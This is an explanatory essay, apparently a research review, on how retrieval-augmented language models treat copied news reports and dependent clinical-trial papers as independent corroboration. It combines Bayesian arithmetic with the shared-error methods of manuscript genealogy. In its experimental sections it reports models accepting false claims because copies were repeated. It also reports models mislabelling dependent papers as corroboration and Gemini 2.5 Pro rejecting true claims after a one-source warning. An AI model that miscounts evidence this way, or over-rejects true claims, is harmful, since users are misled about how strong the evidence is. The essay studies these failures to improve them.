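# Detecting Copied Sources in Retrieval-Augmented AI with the Methods of Manuscript Genealogy

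## Reports, origins and corroboration

A retrieval-augmented model is a language model that answers a question using documents it fetches for that question as well as what it learned in training. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do assistants that companies run over their own files. The documents can contain newer or more specialised facts than the training data, and users can check them. But when five documents contain the same claim, they may be five separate pieces of evidence or one piece copied five times, and how confident anyone should be in the claim depends on which. Editors of ancient and medieval texts face a similar problem when many manuscripts agree, and they have developed methods for working out which manuscript descends from which. The same methods may help with news stories and web pages, though it is not obvious how far they carry over.

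### From question to answer

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe the technique as a chain of steps and credit its name to Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a program called the retriever searches the index for passages that match it, by shared words or by closeness in a numerical representation of meaning. The language model receives the best matches along with the question and writes its answer from both. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the order of these steps in advance. In an agentic system, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and how often.

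The matching step does not select for variety of origin. A reprint matches a question about as well as the original story, so one widely reprinted story can fill most of the retriever's list unless the designer filters out duplicates.

### Five reports, two origins

Suppose a user asks whether last week's fire at a harbour warehouse started in the loading bay. The retriever fetches five newspaper articles, all reporting that it did. Three of the newspapers reprinted a news agency's story, one of them after cutting the agency's credit and the last few paragraphs. A journalist at the fourth newspaper reworded the agency story. A reporter from the fifth went to the harbour and interviewed a night watchman.

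Each of these articles is a report, a document that states the claim. An origin, which some researchers call a root, is the observation, study or first document from which one or more reports descend. The user has five reports and two origins, the agency's story and the watchman's account. The three reprints are copies, which repeat an earlier report word for word or with light editing. The fourth article is a rewrite, which puts an earlier report's content in new words. Corroboration is the support that a report adds beyond that of the reports already counted. Once the user has read one reprint, the other two and the rewrite add no corroboration, but the interview with the watchman does.

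The number of origins depends on the claim and on how far back one looks. If the journalist at the fourth newspaper also called the hospital to ask how many people it had treated, the rewrite has its own origin for the number of injured, but not for where the fire began. If the agency's reporter had heard about the loading bay from the same watchman, all five articles' accounts of where the fire began would trace back to him.

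Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent. All of them had passed the service's own check for a correct final answer. In 85 (33.2%), the assistant had cited several web addresses that led back to a single origin. The figure covers one service and only answers that passed the check, so it does not measure how often copied support leads to a wrong answer. It does show that this kind of check can miss copied support. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is 1945. An answer with two citations from separate origins gets the same full mark as one with three citations from a single origin, although the three citations provide less evidence.

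*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes four common kinds of copying in news: agency stories, articles shared among publications with the same owner, licensed syndication, and press releases that several outlets reproduce. None of these is disreputable, and newsrooms have long allowed for them. Under the two-source rule, an editor wants a second source before printing a claim, and that source must be independent, not just another publication.

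### Wording, descent, reporting and truth

Metales and colleagues distinguish four properties: how similar the wording of two reports is, whether one report derives from another, whether the people behind them gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true. These are easy to confuse. A reader who notices that two articles look alike may conclude that one came from the other, and then doubt what they contain.

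The warehouse fire shows that shared wording and shared origin are only loosely related. The rewrite has few phrases in common with the reprints, yet it is based on the same agency story. Two reporters who never met may both write that the fire started in the loading bay at about two in the morning, because there are only so many ways to say it. Two web pages can even share long stretches of text, such as a login notice or a standard disclaimer, around unrelated stories.

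Two reports may also not be separate reporting even when neither was copied from the other. In the example, each of the three newspapers took the story directly from the agency, so comparing them pair by pair would reveal no copying between them. It would still be wrong to conclude that three newsrooms had looked into the fire. Collusion is harder to detect, because two outlets can agree to publish the same falsehood, each in its own words and without copying the other, and the result looks just like independent reporting.

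Whether a report is copied does not determine whether it is true. If the agency got the story right, the four articles that descend from it are right too, however little work went into them. The watchman, on the other hand, may have been looking the wrong way. Finding out that a report is a copy removes a reason for extra confidence but gives no reason to think the report false.

### Why independent reports agree

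Independent reports, in the sense that matters for evidence, are reports whose errors have nothing to do with each other once one fixes the truth of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* has the standard formal statement. Write A for the claim, E₁ for the first witness's report that A is true, and E₂ for the second witness's report of the same thing. The reports are independent given the truth when

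P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

In words, someone who already knows whether A is true learns nothing about the second report from hearing the first. Philosophers say that the truth of A "screens off" each report from the other.

Without the condition about truth, good reports are not independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two reporters who have no contact each get such claims right 70% of the time. Before hearing either report, a reader should put the chance that the second reporter affirms the claim at 0.50. If the first reporter affirms it, that chance rises to 0.58, which is the chance that both are right (0.7 × 0.7) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3). It rises because the first report is evidence about the facts, and the facts influence the second report. If the reporters are right 95% of the time, the chance rises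 to 0.905. Two careful newspapers will therefore agree on such claims about nine times in ten without seeing each other's pages, so their agreement alone is not a sign of copying.

Computer scientists have relied on the same idea. Truth discovery, a field that tries to pick the right value when databases or websites conflict, often assumes that sources do not copy from each other. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* that this assumption means true values from different sources tend to coincide and false ones tend to differ.

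Gathering information separately is the usual way to get independent errors, but it does not guarantee them. Suppose the wind had driven smoke from another part of the warehouse out through the loading bay. The watchman and the agency's informant, standing on different quays and never speaking, would both probably name the loading bay because they saw the same misleading smoke. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) notes more generally that separate sensors can share noise from their surroundings, and separate datasets can sample the same population.

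### What a copy adds to the odds

The difference between a copy and an independent report is easiest to compute in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Under Bayes's rule, a reader who receives a new report multiplies the current odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving that report if the claim is true divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false.

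A claim starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and a report supports it. If the report is right 70% of the time whether the claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. The odds become 7 to 3, a probability of 0.70. A second supporting report, independent of the first and equally reliable, multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it repeats the claim whether the claim is true or false. Its probability is 1 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3. Bara compares this case with the one in which the second report is independent. The reports look identical in both cases, but they warrant a probability of 0.845 if the second is independent and 0.700 if it is a copy. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases.

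| Evidence for the claim | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| One report and a copy of it | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| Two independent reports | 49 to 9 | 0.845 |
| The five fire reports, counted as two origins | 49 to 9 | 0.845 |
| The five fire reports, wrongly counted as five independent reports | about 69 to 1 | 0.986 |
| Ten copies of one report, wrongly counted as ten independent reports | about 4,784 to 1 | 0.9998 |

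A user who takes the five articles about the fire at face value will put the risk of error at about one in seventy. Someone who knows where the articles came from will put it at nearly one in six. With ten copies the mistake is grotesque: evidence that leaves a 30% chance of error looks like near-certainty. Wittgenstein has a good image for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* quotes, of a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its contents are true. (Wittgenstein was writing about a memory that someone uses to confirm itself, but the newspaper fits the present case without any adjustment.)

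Miscounting does more damage when reports disagree. Suppose the watchman had seen the fire start in the office. Four articles would then place the start of the fire in the loading bay, and one in the office. A reader who treats all five as independent will multiply four factors of 7/3 by one factor of 3/7, which gives odds of about 12.7 to 1 for the loading bay, or a probability of 0.93. But the four articles share one origin, so each location has only one independent report, the factors cancel, and the probability is 0.50. Majority voting has the same weakness. Li and colleagues mention a search for the height of Mount Everest in which the most frequent figure among the top results was 29,035 feet, while the correct one, 29,029, came from Wikipedia. A vote would have picked the wrong height, whether or not the other pages had copied from one another.

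So far the claim has been a simple yes or no, where two mistaken reporters must make the same mistake. Many questions have many possible wrong answers, and independent agreement is then much stronger evidence. Say the fire could have started in any of ten equally likely places, and a mistaken report names one of the nine wrong places at random. One report still gives the place it names a probability of 0.70. Two independent reports that name the same place raise it to 0.98, because two mistaken reporters would rarely pick the same wrong one. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued along these lines in 1946, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, about rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness has a great many stories to choose from, so agreement on a false one would be a remarkable coincidence. A copy repeats the original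 report's answer even when it is wrong, so the probability stays at 0.70, but a reader who mistakes the copy for a second independent report will put it at 0.98.

Lewis held that independent witnesses must also each have some initial credibility for their agreement to support a claim. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is correct if independence means the condition set out above. A witness who is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio for a hundred such independent witnesses is also 1.

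These sums assume that a copy only repeats its source. An editor who rings the fire brigade before reprinting the agency story has done a little reporting, so the reprint deserves some weight, though less than a fully independent report.

### Many manuscripts, one ancestor

Editors of old texts know this arithmetic, even if they do not write it as odds. The author's own manuscript of an ancient work almost never survives, so editors work from copies of copies, which they call witnesses. Each scribe reproduced most of the mistakes in the book being copied and added a few new ones. If a ninth-century scribe misread a word and forty surviving manuscripts descend from that scribe's book, all forty repeat the misreading and are worth about as much as one witness. Two manuscripts from a separate line of descent may well preserve what the author wrote, but an editor who simply counted would print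 the mistake. Editors therefore try to draw up a stemma, a family tree that shows which witnesses descend from which, including the lost ones, before they consider how many witnesses support a reading. Their aim differs from that of a news reader, who wants to know what happened at the harbour rather than to recover a lost text. Even a perfect reconstruction of the agency's story would not show whether the agency was right.

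A research assistant with five articles first needs to know whether anyone can detect that one descends from another, either from the documents themselves or from outside evidence such as dates, agency credits and citations. The next question is how often a detection method misses a copy, and how often it mistakes two independent reports for one. The last is how far confidence should fall when the reader only suspects copying. Confidence is simpler to set in the table above, where the reader knows exactly who copied whom.

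## Whether language models count copies as confirmation

A reader who knows that three newspapers reprinted the same agency story can count them as one source. In the second half of 2026, researchers published several experiments testing whether language models do the same.

Getting the count right takes abilities that can fail separately. With the harbour fire, a model given only the five articles would have to notice that four of them come from the agency's story. If a credit line or a note supplies that fact, the model still has to take it into account. Either way, it then has to weigh the articles as evidence from two origins, not five. A model that threw out all five articles because some were copies would also be wrong, because it would undercount the evidence.

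### Copies without a label

Metales and colleagues used four models as fact-checkers. Two were small, Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Microsoft's phi4 (14 billion). The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both more than a year old by then. In each prompt, the researchers listed some news reports, gave a claim, and asked whether the claim was true or false. Each report consisted of an invented newspaper's name and a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima."

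The researchers also invented the people, so that no model could know the answer from its training. A false claim was one that contradicted the invented facts. Nothing in the prompt distinguished false claims from true ones, and the models accepted both at nearly the same rates. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims, so any acceptance above that rate was due to the reports. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

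| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical reports and a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
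| Three identical reports and a table of their origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three differently worded reports and a note that they rewrite one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models. When three identical reports replaced one, Llama 3.2 switched from rejecting to accepting 52 of the 80 claims, and phi4 switched on 55. Neither model switched from accepting to rejecting any claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to accepting 22 claims and to rejecting 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies had little room to raise its acceptance rate. Its problem was that it usually accepted a claim after one sentence from an unknown newspaper.

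Llama 3.2 and phi4 had some reason to treat identical reports from three outlets as confirmation. The prompt contained only one short sentence per outlet, and independent reporters could easily write the same one. A reader who cannot tell whether three such reports are copies should believe the claim somewhat more than after one. This reasoning does not apply to the prompts in which a single outlet printed the same sentence three times, yet phi4 still accepted 62% of the claims there, compared with 21% after one report. Llama 3.2 accepted none, so its verdicts seem to have depended on the number of different newspaper names.

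Rewording affected the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, but only 76% of those that came three times in the same wording. This is partly reasonable, since identical text is a sign of copying, but it means the model would treat a rewritten copy, like the fourth newspaper's article about the fire, as new confirmation. phi4 accepted nearly every claim whether or not the wording varied, and Llama 3.2 accepted fewer claims when it did.

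When the outlets were well known (Reuters, AP and BBC News), acceptance of identical reports fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious in itself. If so, this is the closest any of the four models came to detecting a copy without being prompted.

Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten identical reports than after three. Prompt length may explain the drop for Llama 3.2, because its acceptance rate also fell, to 40%, when the researchers mixed three copies with seven reports about other subjects. The rate for phi4 did not fall in that test. Some of phi4's answers to the longest prompts were cut off before a verdict, but excluding them only raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%.

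These percentages count verdicts and do not measure confidence. A model would switch its verdict if its probability for a claim rose from just below a half to just above it, so small changes in probability could produce a large effect in the table. A second round, in which the models could also answer "Unsure", partly addresses this problem. phi4 answered "True" to 33% of the false claims after one report and to 96% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 11% and 59%. After one report, both models answered "Unsure" to all or nearly all of the other false claims, so the copies changed many answers from "Unsure" to "True".

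A model's prior knowledge limits the effect of copies. When the models had learned the true fact in training, three copies raised acceptance of a false version from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This offers some protection, but people mostly use search for questions that a model cannot answer from memory, and those are more like the questions about the invented people.

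*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) summarises two conference papers with similar findings. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster and colleagues found that when sources conflict, repeating information from a source that a model gives less weight can reverse the model's preference. Atharv Naphade found that repeating a point in new words can influence models more than distinct supporting documents do.

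Repetition by a single source seems to have much less effect. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems together with a wrong answer from a calculator tool. They repeated the tool's message up to eight times and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how far the odds moved from the right answer towards the wrong one. In Llama-3.3-70B, one message moved the odds by 28.0 units and eight identical messages by 24.1. The largest increase was in the small Gemma-4-E4B, from 22.6 to 28.6. A distinct second message, such as one from the user rather than the tool, moved the odds further, though by less than it would have alone.

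So these models largely discounted exact repeats, which is correct when a calculator reports the same result again. The success is limited because the first wrong message had already moved the odds by a factor of more than a million, so the copies could do little further damage. Eight consecutive messages from one tool are also the easiest kind of copying to recognize. News copies arrive under different names, and different names raised Llama 3.2's acceptance from zero to 71%.

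### Copies with a label

The note in the table tests whether a model can use the information that reports are dependent when it does not have to detect the dependence itself. The note appeared directly after the reports and stated that they were all reprints of one wire story, and so one source, not three. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, any difference the note made could be due to chance. phi4 accepted 82% of the claims when it saw the three reports with the note, but only 21% when it saw one report. This is much stronger evidence of miscounting than the results for unlabelled copies, because the note leaves no reasonable basis for treating the three reports as independent.

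Metales and colleagues also tried a provenance record, which is information about where a report came from, separate from the report's wording. They used a table listing each report's outlet and original source, with the same wire-story number in every row and no advice on how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 responded more to the table than to the note, and phi4 responded to neither.

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to both, but too strongly. If it had counted the three reports as one, its acceptance should have returned to the 64% it showed for a single report. Instead, acceptance fell to zero, and the model also rejected the true claims about invented people. The note also cut its acceptance of differently worded reports from 100% to 36%. A false note declaring identical copies independent did not raise its acceptance. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as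 a warning and did not count sources. That may be tolerable in a system used only to keep out falsehoods, but a research assistant that behaved this way would discard every true story with only one origin, including much true news when it first appears.

But the true-or-false format probably exaggerates the overshoot. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after a single unlabelled report, and for all of them with the note. So the note led to nearly the same answers as a single report. Many of the model's "False" verdicts in the first round may have meant only that there was too little evidence.

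Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on short fictional cases that state who is passing on what. One case asks whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 2 p.m. A trusted record gives its location at 10 a.m., and messengers then pass on later observations. In the first version, one messenger passes on one observation. The researchers then had the messenger repeat the message, had a second messenger pass on the same observation instead, and finally had the second messenger pass on a separate observation, which is the only change that adds new evidence.

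The last three columns show how many percentage points each change moved the model's choices. A minus sign means the change moved them in the opposite direction from new support. The column before those three shows how often the model correctly matched messages to observations when asked directly.

| Model | Matched messages to observations (%) | Message repeated | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
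|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

The models in the table did much better than phi4. All of them responded more to a separate observation than to a second messenger repeating an old one, and GPT-5.4 almost ignored repetition. Claude Opus 4.7 gave repetition some weight. GPT-6 Sol gave a message less weight when it was repeated, which is also a mistake, though perhaps a less harmful one. The values in the last column are harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left these cases unresolved, so there is no correct answer to show whether 75 points is better than 42.

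The cases are also far easier than a list of search results, in which a newspaper may have cut the agency's credit, because each case includes an explicit statement that two messages pass on the same observation.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

Krishna and colleagues studied a kind of dependence that comparing wording may well miss. A clinical trial often produces several papers, first on the main results and later on particular outcomes or groups of patients. A later paper reports something new, so it isn't a copy or a rewrite, but the patients are the same. If the patients given the drug happened to be the ones who would have improved anyway, both papers will make the drug look better than it is.

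The main example concerns the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraine. A 2017 paper on the STRIVE trial supported this claim. A 2021 paper reanalysed the trial's data and reported that the drug prevented whole attacks and did not just reduce the number of days with migraine. The results of ARISE, a separate trial with its own patients, were published in 2018. Someone who has read the first STRIVE paper gains independent support from ARISE but not from the second STRIVE paper. The trials' registration numbers show which papers report on the same trial.

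The researchers tested recognition and aggregation in separate calls, so that a model's answer to one question could not influence its answer to the other. In the recognition test, the model saw the first STRIVE paper and both candidates, and had to choose the candidate that added independent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten calls, five with the candidates in each order. In the aggregation test, the model saw the first STRIVE paper with one added paper and filled in a form about how well the evidence supported the claim, including whether there was independent corroboration. When the added paper was the second STRIVE paper, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent corroboration in all five calls.

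The same thing happened with a drug for asthma and a treatment for kidney disease. Across nine medical claims, including these three, GPT-5.5 correctly found no new support in all 45 calls that added an exact repeat or nothing, so it was not marking everything as corroboration. Its mistakes came when the added source was a different paper based on the same patients.

The number of cases is small. Krishna and colleagues call a claim with its set of papers a family, and only five of the study's 14 families test this kind of dependence by itself, three in the original set and two in a later one. The fifteen wrong answers out of fifteen came from asking three questions five times each, and the repetitions only show that the model is consistent. GPT-5.5 made the same error in the two later families, in four out of five calls for each, which adds some support.

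There is even less evidence for the other models, because the researchers rejected any answer that broke the required format or misquoted a passage. All 550 of GPT-5.5's answers passed, while the four smaller models had between 395 and 480 valid answers each. Qwen3-4B identified the independent trial in all three original families, but gave usable aggregation answers in only two, and made the error in both. Ministral-3-8B identified the trial but made the error in one family. Gemma and Llama chose the right trial in five calls out of ten, the same score a model would get by giving the same letter every time, so their results can't show whether they recognize the independent trial but fail to use that knowledge.

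A more serious doubt is that the two prompts differ in how they treat independence. The recognition prompt explains that a later analysis of the same trial does not count as independent, while the aggregation prompt uses the term "independent corroboration" without defining it. GPT-5.5 may have interpreted the term as many people would, to mean another published paper that agrees. In that case, its answers would differ because of the wording, not because it failed to apply a distinction it could recognise. The researchers also used the form entry as their main measure and the model's numerical support scores only as a diagnostic. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.5 mislabelled the evidence, but not that its confidence in erenumab rose too far.

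The finding matters in practice even if the missing definition of independence fully explains it, because people who ask an assistant how strong the evidence for a drug is will not usually define the term.

### The same gap elsewhere

The gap between recognising something and using it also appears in tasks unrelated to copying, so it does not depend on that one ambiguous phrase. Zhang and colleagues gave models two sources that disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four. They then swapped the track records and changed nothing else. When asked, Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change its choice in any of 300 cases. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and changed its choice after every swap.

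Low sensitivity is not always a mistake, though. A further set of cases also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence. In these cases, whether two reports came from one observation or two made a difference of only 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 70.2 for GPT-5.4. But agreement between sources that are right only half the time is worthless, and a source that is right seven times in eight may be enough by itself to settle a choice between two options. GPT-6 Sol's choices followed the track records almost entirely.

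Kawada and Kellis found a starker example in logic puzzles, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Eleven of twelve models rejected at least 90% of wrong solutions when asked to check them. But when the models were asked to solve the same puzzles with a wrong solution in the prompt, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B adopted every wrong solution, even though it had rejected all of them as a checker.

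Impossible statistics also sway models. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote workplace conversations in which four sources gave different estimates and one backed its figure with an impossible statistic. In one version, that source claimed to know a customer retention rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point from data on 2,400 customers. All six models caught this error at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the source alone. In the conversations, impossible statistics still gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as valid ones did.

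Models may fail to use this ability because they answer without checking, though the cause is not settled. In a set of harder science problems, Kawada and Kellis allowed up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of working, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, and its rate of adopting wrong answers fell from 45% in the shortest third of its workings to 21% in the longest third. Metales and colleagues likewise gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the smallest reasoning budget it allows. AI research assistants that reason at length may therefore do better than these figures suggest. Longer reasoning is unlikely to eliminate the errors, however, since GPT-5.5 made its errors about clinical trials with reasoning set to medium.

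People show a similar split. Psychologists and economists use the term correlation neglect for treating dependent reports as independent. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurance company. After one expert reported arson, most participants preferred to hear next from an expert who had not read that report rather than from one who had read it before writing. But when they read both new reports, the independent one did not change their belief in arson any more than the other did. The comparison with language models is loose, because the expert who had read the first report also examined the evidence himself instead of just copying, and because each participant judged both reports in turn while trying to imagine having seen only one.

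### Telling a model how to count

If models can recognise dependence but do not apply it, an instruction may be enough to correct them. Krishna and colleagues tried this in their two later families, on early treatment of HIV and on lung cancer. They told the model to group the papers by trial before judging. They also told it that further papers from one trial may supply detail but not independent corroboration, and that a different trial may count if it is relevant and agrees. In both families, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to none. It still credited the independent trial in every call, so it did not overcorrect as Gemini 2.5 Pro had with the one-source note. One likely reason is that the instruction, unlike the note, explained what still counts.

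The instruction helped the weaker models less. Ministral-3-8B went from five errors in five to none on lung cancer but gave no usable answers on HIV. Qwen3-4B and Gemma made the error every time in both families, with or without the instruction. In the kidney disease family, Qwen3-4B still made the error when told explicitly how the added paper related to the first trial, although the same statement corrected GPT-5.5.

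Zhang and colleagues used three Qwen models to separate the effect of supplying facts from that of supplying a rule. They first added a paragraph before the question restating the relevant facts, including which messages came from which observation. This made the models less sensitive to a separate observation than the original prompt had, reducing its effect from 59 points to 45 in Qwen3.5-27B and from 29 to 15 in Qwen3.6-27B. When they instead put the same facts in an organised list and added a rule that repeated reports from the same evidence are not independent corroboration, the effect rose to 73 and 45 points respectively, well above its level with the same list and no rule. For these models, information about origins helped little without an instruction on how to use it.

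The rule did not produce exact counting either. With it in the prompt, repeating a message should not have changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices, but it moved them 17 points in the opposite direction from new support. Pradhan and Goley found a broader version of this problem. When they gave models a checklist of the statistical errors to look for, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 0.39, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's estimate, but the influence of valid statistics also fell, by 0.18. They describe the general result as blanket scepticism, which seems slightly overstated for GPT-5.4, where the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and that of valid statistics by only 0.04.

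Instructions of this kind also require someone to know which reports belong together. Krishna and colleagues could supply trial numbers, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the cases themselves. For phi4, which used neither the note nor the table, Metales and colleagues had more success removing copies from the input, but they had to find the copies first.

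## Why shared errors are evidence of copying

Two careful newspapers agree most of the time because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that one copied the other. Editors of manuscripts have the same problem, so they ignore most agreements and look at mistakes. Two scribes may have copied the same correct word faithfully from different books, but if their manuscripts share an odd mistake, probably one scribe made it and later scribes reproduced it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to the way teachers look for cheating in a multiple-choice quiz. They suspect pupils who give the same wrong answers, since pupils who give the same right answers may both have studied.

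The principle is usually named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist famous for reconstructing a lost manuscript of the Roman poet Lucretius, but he deserves only part of the credit. Camps and Cafiero (2012), in *Genealogical variant locations and simplified stemma*, point out that Lachmann never drew a stemma in his editions, and that other scholars published the first ones between 1827 and 1832. Paolo Trovato, in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), dates the method to 1872, when the French scholar Gaston Paris published an edition that systematically grouped manuscripts by shared errors alone. Paul Lejay stated the rule in full in 1888.

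### Three manuscripts of a satire

In another chapter of Roelli's handbook, Paolo Chiesa works through a real example, the *Apocolocyntosis*. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote this satire on the emperor Claudius shortly after Claudius died. Its three main manuscripts date from the ninth to the twelfth century and are now in St Gallen, Valenciennes and London. Four places in the text are enough to show how the manuscripts are related.

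| Seneca's words | St Gallen | Valenciennes | London | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| erat resonante | fratrae sonante | correct | correct | The other two do not descend from St Gallen |
| ac talibus | correct | actibus | actibus | Valenciennes and London share an ancestor that St Gallen lacks |
| Fabam | fama or famam | fama or famam | fama or famam | All three share an ancestor that already had the mistake |
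| mimum | correct | nimium | nimium | Very little |

None of the three manuscripts descends from another. The St Gallen manuscript is the oldest, so it cannot be a copy of either of the others. In a passage about a rattling dice box, its scribe wrote "fratrae sonante", which makes no sense. The other two have the right words, which their scribes could hardly have recovered from that. The London manuscript is the latest, so the Valenciennes one cannot descend from it, and the Valenciennes manuscript has mistakes of its own that rule it out as the London one's ancestor.

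In the second row, two scribes are unlikely to have written the meaningless "actibus" independently. An earlier scribe probably wrote it in a manuscript, now lost, from which the two manuscripts that share it descend. The third row involves a Roman expression for the worst kind of theatre, the "faba-mime" or bean farce. Medieval scribes did not know it, and all three manuscripts have a word for fame instead of bean. Chiesa concludes that the mistake was already in a common ancestor. He gives little weight to the last row as further evidence for grouping Valenciennes with London, since two scribes could easily have each replaced the rare "mimum" with the common "nimium".

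Given this result, an editor counts Valenciennes and London as one witness where they agree against St Gallen. That leaves one witness on each side, so the editor must choose between the readings on other grounds. The result does not rely on the thousands of words on which all three manuscripts agree.

### Errors that join and errors that separate

A significant error is both a joining error and a separating error. Two scribes are unlikely to make a joining error independently, so manuscripts that share one probably have a common ancestor. A later scribe is unlikely to correct a separating error, so a manuscript without it probably does not descend from one that has it.

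A mistake that helps show that two manuscripts are related may not help show that one wasn't copied from the other, and vice versa. Suppose a scribe copying a long list of similar names skips one. Another scribe may well skip the same name, so the gap is poor evidence that two manuscripts are related. But nobody reading the shortened list could guess which name was missing, so a manuscript that includes the name was not copied from one that omits it. A grotesque misspelling of a common word is better evidence that two manuscripts are related, because two scribes would hardly invent it separately. But any competent reader would correct it, so a manuscript with the normal spelling may still descend from one with the misspelling.

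The best separating errors make sense, because people have no reason to correct a mistake they can't recognise. Camps and Cafiero cite the German classicist Paul Maas for this point, and therefore exclude words that do not exist from the evidence they use to build a stemma. They also exclude differences of spelling, synonyms, changes of tense or case and simple changes of word order, because medieval scribes altered such things freely. By their standard "fratrae sonante" is an imperfect separating error, since a scribe who sees gibberish may try to correct it. Chiesa's inference therefore depends on how hard the correction would have been.

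### Which reading came first

Shared readings are useful for grouping manuscripts only if the editor knows which reading is the mistake. Suppose manuscripts A and B have one word where C and D have another. If A and B have the mistake, they probably share an ancestor that C and D lack, while C and D may each have preserved the author's word independently. If C and D have the mistake, the opposite holds. An editor who misidentifies the mistake will treat two independent manuscripts as a single family and count their evidence once instead of twice.

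Editors decide which reading came first by considering grammar, metre, sense and the mistakes scribes tend to make. A scribe who had never heard of the bean farce could easily turn "Fabam" into "famam", but it is hard to imagine one making the opposite change by accident. In many places the evidence is less clear, and Camps and Cafiero postpone the decision. If the author wrote only one version, two competing readings cannot both be original, so at least one copying error separates the manuscripts that have one reading from those that have the other. The disagreement shows where the manuscript family divides, though not which side is closer to the author, and programs that build trees from differences can start from these divisions.

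Mistakes can also indicate which of two documents, A and B, is the copy. If B has all of A's mistakes and a few more, B probably descends from A. If each has mistakes that the other lacks and that nobody could have corrected, neither descends from the other, and any mistakes they share must come from an earlier document.

### What the method assumes

In 1985 the textual scholar Michael Weitzman listed the assumptions behind this reasoning, and Camps and Cafiero quote the list. In slightly different words, it runs:

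1. The author left no alternative readings.
2. Every manuscript except the original was copied from a single source.
3. No two scribes made the same error independently.
4. No scribe removed an error by guessing the right reading.
5. Every manuscript that survives or has surviving descendants, except the original, introduced at least one new error, at a place where no other such manuscript had yet gone wrong.
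6. Critics can recognise at least one of the new errors in each of these manuscripts as an error.

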